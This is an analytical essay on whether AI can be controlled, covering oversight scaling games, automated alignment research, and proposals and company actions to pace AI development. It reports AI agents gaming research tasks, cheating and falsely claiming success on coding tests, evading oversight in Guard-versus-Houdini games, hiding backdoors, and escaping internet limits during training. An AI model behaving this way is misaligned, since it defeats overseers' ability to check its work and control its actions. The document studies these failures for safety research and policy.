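In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy complains that safety researchers assume the control problem is solvable although nobody has shown that it is. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that improves itself, and argues that partial safety isn't enough when the possible harm includes extinction. He also argues that control and safety conflict. To illustrate this, he imagines four ways a self-driving car might treat a passenger who wants it to stop:

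- Under explicit control, it stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym, because it thinks exercise would do them good.

Yampolskiy concludes that no arrangement provides both control and safety, using a self-driving car as an example. A car that follows orders literally will also follow dangerous ones, and the passenger loses control if the car instead decides what is best.

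This conclusion depends on a very strict idea of control. If the passenger can overrule the car on the way to the rest stop, most people would say the passenger is still in control. The problem of corrigibility is whether a superintelligence would keep accepting such corrections. It is unsolved but may be solvable. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's objection that an impossibility claim covers every design anyone will ever think of, so a single working design would refute it. He also quotes Christiano, who thinks early failures are weak evidence of impossibility. Christiano adds that a proof of impossibility would be useful, because developers who knew they couldn't control a system could more easily agree not to build it.

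Yampolskiy also quotes an argument about AI systems as a group. Even if one developer builds a safe system, somebody else could remove the safeguards from a copy or build another system without any. A technical solution would therefore protect people only if other developers used it too and nobody stole a model and changed it. The argument doesn't show that any particular system is uncontrollable.

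### Oversight as the gap widens

If developers can't be certain that oversight will work, they need to know how often it fails. *Confirmation bias* (2025) defines "scalable oversight" research as the search for ways to let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. In debate, one such method, two strong systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a weaker judge, and each has a reason to expose the other's errors. In recursive reward modelling, another method, models that have learned people's preferences help train more capable models.

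Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how the success of oversight depends on the difference in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading oversight. They rated the models' general ability by their Elo scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models. With a gap of 400 points, people should prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. The table gives the estimated success of oversight when Houdini is 400 points ahead.

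| Game | The Guard's task | Oversight succeeds | Who gains more from greater ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer in a group | 13.5% | Guard |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | Guard |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% | Houdini |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% | Guard |

Debate looks best, with a success rate of 51.7%, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time, so this is hardly better than no oversight. Success rates generally fall further as the capability gap widens.

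These estimates already allow for oversight in several steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next if it passes. This can help a great deal if the Guard's job is easier than Houdini's. Suppose the Guard has a 600-point advantage in the game when the two models are equally capable, and people want to oversee a model 1,000 points more capable than the one they trust. In a single step, the Guard is 400 points behind and succeeds 9% of the time. In five steps of 200 points, it is 400 points ahead each time, so it succeeds 91% of the time at each step and 62% of the time overall. Beyond about six steps, the overall chance falls because each step is another opportunity to fail. If the Guard has no advantage when the models are equally capable, extra steps only reduce the overall chance of success.

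Christiano's bootstrapping plan therefore needs both small steps and an overseer with some advantage over the other model, such as the ability to inspect that model's work without time pressure.

The games are much simpler than real oversight, and the models deceived only because they were instructed to. The more capable Houdinis were better at writing a working backdoor but no better at hiding one. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of real risk, but the experiment shows that the effect of a capability gap varies a lot with the task.

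Engels and colleagues also calculate how the risk accumulates. If each round of oversight has the same independent chance p of failing irreversibly, people still have control after n rounds with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% risk per round, the chance of keeping control falls to one half after 69 rounds. With a 10% risk, it falls to one half in fewer than seven. If a new generation of AI arrives every six months, this takes about 34 years at 1% risk and a little over three years at 10%. If one arrives every month, it takes less than six years at 1% and about seven months at 10%. An intelligence explosion would therefore increase the risk per year even if each generation were no harder to oversee than the last.

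### Training a strong model with a weak one

Weak-to-strong training tests whether a strong model can learn from a less capable one. The strong model trains on the weak model's answers, including the wrong ones. Ideally, the strong model learns the intended task instead of copying the weak model's errors.

Researchers study this question by training a strong AI model on a weaker model's answers. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a system more capable than they are. Researchers then measure how much of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's potential performance the strong model recovers. For example, if the weak model scores 60% on a test and the strong one would score 80% after training on correct answers, the gap is 20 percentage points. If the strong model reaches 70% after training on the weak model's answers, it has recovered half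 the gap, which is recorded as 0.5.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. Both models the agents worked with were small, and the task was to judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

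The methods transferred unevenly to other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best one recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics but 0.47 in coding. The second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics and made coding worse. One of the leading methods made no measurable difference when the team applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. This is weak evidence that the approach fails at scale, because the team tried only one method and used a simple way of scoring.

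Some agents also bypassed the problem. One ignored the teacher and had the strong model choose the most common answer to a mathematics question, because that answer was usually right. The researchers caught such tricks and disqualified the results.

The researchers could measure the recovered gap only because the experiment had an answer key. Nobody would have a key for questions that only a superhuman system could answer. The strong model also had no reason to resist its training, so the experiment can't show what would happen if a system were trying to mislead its teacher.

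### Ten known failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), working with Anthropic, then tried automated research on a wider range of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards).

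For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to retrain a small model. Each attempt could use about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks but not the test questions, and the researchers kept one benchmark hidden from them. The evaluation rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

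The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on the hidden benchmarks. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and reduced the bad behaviour in almost all of a separate set of simulated conversations. For seven of the failures, 28 experienced safety researchers had also proposed methods, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal every time, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents, because the people had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

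The study also included an early test of a weaker model aligning a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its usual alignment training. After about 60 hours, this version scored 65% on a test covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. But the weaker model was only two points behind the stronger one on the Epoch Capabilities Index (156 and 158), or about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate, a far smaller gap than people overseeing a superintelligence would face.

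### Why unknown failures are different

The agents succeeded by trying many methods and keeping those that scored well. This requires a score, and nobody has a benchmark for a failure that nobody has noticed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and the title of their paper limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. (The title of a blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits the qualification.)

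Progress on known failures might help with unknown ones if they share a cause. For example, training that made a model care more about honesty could prevent kinds of deception that no test covers. But training could also remove only the behaviour that the tests detect and leave its cause in place, and the developers would then lose a warning sign. When the agents worked on a single benchmark, their improvements didn't carry over well even to other tests of the same failure. This is a reason to use varied tests and not to expect much protection against failures very different from the ones tested.

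Some failures may also appear only after a system has worked independently for days. Testing a fix would then take days instead of minutes, and Chen and colleagues expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability as a result. They did not check whether their improvements would persist through extensive further training on other tasks.

They suggest training a model to predict which new failures the next generation will have, by practicing on earlier generations. This could extend the range of failures developers know to test for, but the forecasts would be least reliable for abilities that no earlier model had.

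### Errors that pass to the next generation

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan much like Christiano's. Agent 1 helps people gather evidence that Agent 2 is safe, and if the evidence is good enough, Agent 2 joins the research on Agent 3.

Suppose Agent 1 designs a test of honesty that misses one kind of lie. Developers use the test to train and approve Agent 2, which still tells that kind of lie. Agent 2 then uses the same test in its research on Agent 3, so every later result looks more reassuring than it should. This could happen without any agent intending harm. Chan and colleagues also describe a deliberate version, in which a system with the wrong goals could "poison" the development of its successors.

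Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' research errors to be harder to find than people's. If developers train agents on human approval, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers overlook. Agents may also make mistakes that people rarely make, such as giving a test a file name that reveals its purpose to the model taking it. And they could produce more research than people have time to check.

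The errors may also be correlated. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption and would miss the flaw if that assumption were false. If the assumption has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten miss the flaw is at least one in twenty. Agents with the same training are likely to share assumptions, and people may not know which ones.

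Science usually corrects such errors when later experiments contradict earlier ones. This is less reliable for alignment, because evidence that a safety assessment was wrong may come only after a dangerous system is in use. Models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Such cheating is easy to detect when the testers know the task is impossible, but people checking real research often won't know the right answer.

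### Stopping inherited errors

To find out whether oversight catches these errors, researchers need problems whose answers they know and the overseers don't. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents research questions that people answered only after the agents' training data ends. Non-experts could supervise work that an expert can grade, or one team could hide errors in a collection of papers and another could try to find them with AI help.

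They also suggest replacing a large body of research with a few new studies designed to capture what it found. People could check the new studies more carefully and would have fewer hidden connections to trace. But they would have to trust that the agent producing the studies had left out nothing important.

Existing scalable-oversight methods often divide a hard judgement into easier ones. This may help people spot faults in a single study, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that the methods don't yet provide a way to combine many uncertain results that may all be wrong for the same reason. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading company using such methods in production.

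A different approach, known as AI control, is meant to limit the damage a model can do, given that it may be working against its developers. Developers have started to apply it to agents as they run. The same paper notes that nobody has yet demonstrated a complete argument that such measures make a powerful and possibly misaligned system safe to deploy. The measures also give developers no way to tell when the risks of automated research have become too great.

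Automation could make oversight both easier and harder. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. AI tools could narrow the gap by checking more work than people can. But a company might skip some of those checks to save time or money, and more powerful systems would need more checks.

### When reasoning becomes harder to read

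Much current oversight depends on models writing out their reasoning. Chen and colleagues used an AI monitor to read what agents had written and done in 1,601 attempts, and it identified cheating in 39. Most of these agents had resubmitted a method hoping for a luckier score, and one wrote that this was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". None of these attempts became a reported result. But the monitor may have missed some cheating, and Chen and colleagues say the agents weren't trying hard to hide it.

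This kind of monitoring may be getting less reliable. OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, and Chan and colleagues report that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee. If the trend continues, developers will lose one of their best ways of detecting bad intentions just as they hand over more research to AI systems. Developers might still be able to reverse the trend, since they can measure how well a model's reasoning reveals what it is doing and train models to improve on this. The training would have to make the reasoning more truthful, because a model could instead learn to write explanations that only look harmless.

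In 2026, AI agents from more than one developer did things they were not authorised to do, and developers paused some of their work afterwards. These incidents are evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that control is not particularly hard, but they are weaker evidence where the safeguards were badly run.

### What would favour each side

The strongest evidence for control would come from systems that were actively trying to escape oversight. Researchers could repeat the games of Engels and colleagues on realistic tasks, with models trained to deceive instead of told to. Bootstrapping would look much more promising if several small steps in capability kept success rates high as the total gap grew. If success rates fell sharply even with small steps, a fast explosion would probably leave people without reliable oversight.

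Another test would be to train a hidden fault into a model and ask automated researchers to find it, without giving them a benchmark or a description of the fault. If they regularly found such faults, that would suggest they can do more than improve a known score. If they fixed the visible problems and declared the model safe but missed the fault, that would be a bad sign.

Weak-to-strong methods also need to work on leading models, across capability gaps much wider than two points on Epoch's index. A single failure with Claude Sonnet 4 is weak evidence, but repeated failures would suggest that success on small models doesn't transfer.

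The case that control is impossible would be much stronger if it rested on a theorem about the kinds of learned system that developers build, rather than one about arbitrary programs. A proof that a useful learned system avoids some important kind of harm would be evidence against that case. Such proofs would be especially valuable because experiments are less informative if a model can recognise a test and behave well only during it.

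## Whether people can control the pace

Testing whether oversight works takes time, and so does passing a law or negotiating a treaty. Supporters of "pacing" want to limit how fast AI improves so that this work can keep up. They have to persuade companies and countries that fear falling behind, and they need a way to check that everyone who agrees to slow down does so.

### What speed does to laws and leads

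If AI progressed at ten times today's pace, a law that took a year to pass would be long out of date when it arrived, because AI would have advanced as much in that year as it now does in ten. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello while an army cuts down his forest.

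*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the twentieth century unfolding at the same tenfold speed. In this scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the actual negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier. Faster technology doesn't speed up human thought, so the effect is like events keeping their old pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

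If AI progress became ten times faster, a four-month lead would equal forty months of progress at the present pace. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. After a tenfold speedup, a lead of that size would equal five to ten years of present progress.

A company that stopped alone would also fall further behind. If it stopped for six weeks while its rivals advanced at that speed, it would fall behind by about 14 months of present progress. At the roughly twofold speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic, it would fall behind by about three months. A company therefore loses the least ground by stopping before an explosion, when the evidence that anyone needs to stop is weakest.

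### A model of the race

Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale* quotes Joe Benton, who left one of Anthropic's safety teams, as writing that many safety researchers feel trapped. He said they think that if their company stops, less conscientious people will take its place, and that if it continues, it may help cause enormous harm.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this dilemma. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the hostility between teams. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad to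 a team as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more than losing. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so each team chooses

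s = µ/(en),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more hostility both reduce caution. A larger µ increases it, because cutting corners then matters less than ability.

If every team knows every capability, the most capable team always wins. It chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team, or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. That is the most safety it can afford. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions far enough to overtake. The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 4:

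| Teams | Hostility (e) | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous in every row. Extra competitors usually do too, with an exception in the last two rows. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five teams.

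In the model, even knowledge of a team's own capability adds to the danger, which seems to count against proposals to make companies report their progress. But companies could report to a regulator without telling their rivals, and in every row of the table the danger is lower when teams know only their own capability than when they know everyone's. The model also has no way for teams to inspect one another's precautions or make binding promises. Armstrong and his co-authors note that teams who coordinated could agree to be more careful than any of them would be alone. To trust such an agreement, they would need information about one another's safety, which is different from information about capability.

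*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested the idea in a game where participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Participants found unsafe choices attractive when these offered a chance to recover from a disadvantage, and some kept making them even at substantial risk to themselves. Rivals' earlier choices also influenced what participants chose. The results fit the case in which weaker teams take more risks, but they come from exploratory analyses of a game, so they are modest evidence about companies.

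### What companies did on their own in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Semafor reported, the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The leader in the race model likewise takes only as much care as its lead allows.

The pauses came later in the year, after AI agents had attacked systems outside their tests. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment. It kept its largest planned such run on hold until 28 August, and began rolling out GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting it. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. METR found that Anthropic completed three unreleased models between July and October, so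 the pause did not stop it from producing new models.

In September, an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training. The company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards, which left OpenAI itself to judge when to end the pause. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI researchers' typical daily spending on agents still rose sharply in the month to October, so automated research at the company either continued during the pause or recovered quickly.

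Anthropic went further in November, postponing the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. This time, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that the company will use the time to improve security, having found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

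Companies can evidently stop some of their work for weeks without going out of business. None of these episodes tested whether a company would hold back for many months while a rival overtook it. In each case, the company that paused also decided when it was safe to resume.

Holding back a release also differs from slowing research. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported pacing but said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. A company can use an unreleased model to build the next one, so holding back a release protects the public from misuse but barely slows the feedback loop. Even delaying a training run may set progress back by less than the length of the delay, because researchers can keep improving the methods they will use in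 it.

### What "pacing" would mean

People mean different things by slowing down. By August 2026, AI company employees had published a letter in favour of pacing the frontier. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026) quotes Dean Ball, one of the signatories, as saying that he and most signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". This limit on future acceleration might allow progress to become three times as fast, but not ten times. Another person in the same discussion preferred this to a pause but did not know how to impose a speed limit or measure the speed.

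Amodei (2026) makes the fullest case from inside a company for pacing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers couldn't have used the time well. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thinks another year or two before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. He also argues for acting quickly because, within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly aligned as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, might take over the entire internet.

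He first proposes placing outside evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's, to check whether it follows its own safety practices and to report incidents. Banks sometimes have supervisors of this kind. He then wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which may require the American government to waive competition law. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he would also restrict China's access to advanced chips to keep it from overtaking the United States during a slowdown.

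Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. Six METR researchers have worked with Anthropic's new models since mid-October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes this but says that the companies have not given evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. This limitation is serious because the methods a company most wants to hide may be the ones that determine how fast its models improve.

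### A waiting period for new models

In June, Amodei asked for government power to block the deployment of dangerous models (Ryan, 2026, *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*). By November he was asking for rules on what companies do before deployment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessment, testing and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, and set conditions that companies must meet before advancing the frontier.

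The speed limit is a waiting period that would give people time to study a new model before it helps build its successor. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier in research on later models, except for safety work. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

Such a rule sets a minimum for the generation time, which Ord considers the crucial quantity in an explosion. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only four rounds a year and a 60-day wait six. If each round doubled capability, capability would grow 16-fold or 64-fold a year. A 14-day wait would allow 26 rounds and a 67-million-fold increase, so Anthropic's present rule would do little to contain an explosion on its own.

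The longer wait would already make a difference. Three models between July and October is roughly one every six weeks, so a model that had to wait 60 to 90 days could not help with the next one, and often not with the one after that.

But the rule limits only the number of rounds. A company could use a larger automated workforce to make a bigger advance in each one, leaving people the same 90 days to study a stranger system. Developers might also keep improving an approved model in steps too small to count as a new frontier model, so regulators would have to define which changes restart the 90-day period.

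### Seeing, limiting and responding

Chan and colleagues' first priority is letting outsiders see how companies use AI for research. They find that current reporting laws either don't adequately cover this internal use or don't specify what to report. They want figures on how fast research is moving and how much of it is automated, and they want to know who decides to give research agents wider access. Outside evaluators might also test systems before companies use them internally, or supervise research from inside the company, much as resident inspectors monitor nuclear plants on site.

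They also suggest limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period, which is the most direct form of pacing but probably the hardest to enforce. Suppose a government capped progress at 30 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, twice the recent rate. A company near the cap would benefit if its model scored badly on the benchmarks, and the regulator would need scores for unreleased models. METR has had trouble measuring the best current systems, which suggests that such a cap could fail when progress was fastest. A waiting period would be easier to check, because an inspector would need only the dates and a record of which model did what.

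Preparing for incidents requires less agreement about speed. Chan and colleagues want companies, governments and data-centre operators to work out beforehand how to stop particular research workloads. They also suggest running some automated research on isolated networks, so that agents cannot escape and nobody can easily steal the results. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Congressman Ted Lieu made a more basic request, asking Amodei to certify that Anthropic can turn off its models and agents now and in the future. A company could demonstrate this in drills, though a drill would be less convincing if the agents detected that it was a drill.

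### Checking an agreement by watching data centres

An agreement between rivals is worth little if they can cheat unnoticed. Verification proposals concentrate on chips because large training runs and running many AI systems as researchers both require many of them. The data centres that house these chips use a great deal of electricity and are hard to hide. Inspectors could count the chips and examine records of how operators use them.

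A limit on automated research would be hard to check because the same chips can switch between permitted work, such as answering customers' questions, and forbidden work, such as running research agents. Inspectors would need some access to the workloads to tell the two apart, and companies and governments would worry about leaking secrets. Inspectors could also miss undeclared chips.

A software-driven explosion would make a treaty even harder to verify. In the scenario where algorithmic efficiency doubles nine times in 17 months, a system that takes 100,000 chips to train at the start takes about 200 at the end. A treaty that covered only the largest data centres would then miss projects as capable as those it was written to control. The leading projects would still benefit from more chips, so monitoring could limit them for longer. But verification would work best if countries set it up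 before an explosion, while dangerous projects still need many chips.

Chan and colleagues add that countries should share information about incidents, rehearse crises in war games and make clear how they would respond if another country scaled up automated research. Otherwise a country that feared losing permanently might threaten its rival, or attack first. The United States and China agreed in September on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which could reduce misunderstandings but does not limit either country's research.

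### The case against slowing down

Slower progress delays the benefits of AI. This matters personally to Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and who thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. As a rough estimate, if advanced AI would bring T years of benefits and a catastrophe would destroy them all, a one-year delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 1/T. For 50 years of benefits, that is two percentage points.

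Someone who accepts Christiano's figure of a 15% risk over three years should support the delay if it removes at least two of those 15 percentage points. Someone who puts the total risk below 2% should reject the delay however well researchers used the time. Counting more future years lowers the two-point threshold, so part of the disagreement is about how much weight to give people who are not yet alive. Medicine also depends on slow trials, so a year's delay in AI might delay cures by less than a year.

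Critics also worry about who would control a slowdown. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow down every company except a favoured one. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, complains in the Freedom Bunker article that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who would restrain it. Le Pogam also expects that rules only large companies can afford to follow will protect them from competition. In the race model, fewer competitors usually means more caution, so a rule that reduces competition could make disaster less likely and still give a few companies too much power.

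The American government has objected mainly on grounds of competition. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, reports that President Trump answered Amodei's September essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the essay as an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance. Amodei's support for chip restrictions makes that suspicion easier to understand, since it is hard to ask a rival to join a slowdown while also trying to keep it behind.

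Narayanan, Kapoor and others who favour resilience would rather build defences across society, which can work even when nobody knows how fast AI is improving. But some defences take longer to build than the threats they are meant to stop. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that speeds up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. In cybersecurity, where attack and defence can both run at machine speed, defences have a better chance of keeping up even if nobody controls the pace of AI development.

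Others think pacing is too weak. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* (2026) reports. Congressman Ro Khanna wants to ban self-improving AI and create criminal penalties. Amodei replies that even a pause is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz points out that the concern about authoritarian states would disappear if every country joined the pause, and he wants Amodei to say whether he would support one in that case.

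### Promises and laws in December 2026

Most of what exists is voluntary. The table separates what each measure does from whether anyone can enforce it.

| Measure | Legal force | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | None; the companies volunteered | None, though evaluators could check one |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | None | Slight |
| Anthropic's training delay | None | Temporary, until at least January 2027 |
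| White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors | None; six companies signed it in September | None |
| California's and New York's AI safety laws | Binding; New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 | None; they deal with safety plans and incident reports |
| Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days | None yet; a proposal | Substantial |
| Ban on superintelligence | None yet; a bill | Would end lawful development |

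A company can abandon a promise when it becomes burdensome, as Anthropic did in February. A law also binds companies that made no promise, but it works only if inspectors can detect violations and the penalties exceed the gain from breaking it. Mowshowitz doubts that risk reports would constrain a company set on following only the letter of the rule. He notes that Anthropic has already written one safety framework for California's law and keeps another as its real policy.

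According to Punto Informatico, the new Congress, with its Democratic majority, is more likely to pass an AI law, but Trump could veto it. Congress might also add a clause that stops states from passing stricter rules. Amodei and Mowshowitz oppose a broad version of this clause, and Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they comply with the law.

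### What would show that pacing works

An early test comes in January, when Anthropic's training delay is due to end. Amodei says the company will extend it if security and alignment have not improved enough. If Anthropic published its criteria, failed to meet them and kept delaying while Google released stronger models, that would be much better evidence of restraint than any pause so far. If it resumed training on schedule, outsiders would need METR's judgement to know whether security and alignment had improved enough or the company had become unwilling to wait.

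A speed limit should also have a measurable effect. If a longer waiting period works, the rate at which Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, gain points should stop rising even as AI does more of the research. The rate should also stop rising at other companies, because a slowdown at one could move talent and customers to its rivals.

The extra time must also make AI safer. Researchers could test this by hiding faults in a model and recording how many reviewers find during waiting periods of different lengths. If reviewers found many more in 90 days than in 14, regulators would have a reason to require the longer wait. Governments could test verification with similar trials at data centres. One team would run a forbidden training job among ordinary work, and another would try to detect it from the records that a treaty would provide.
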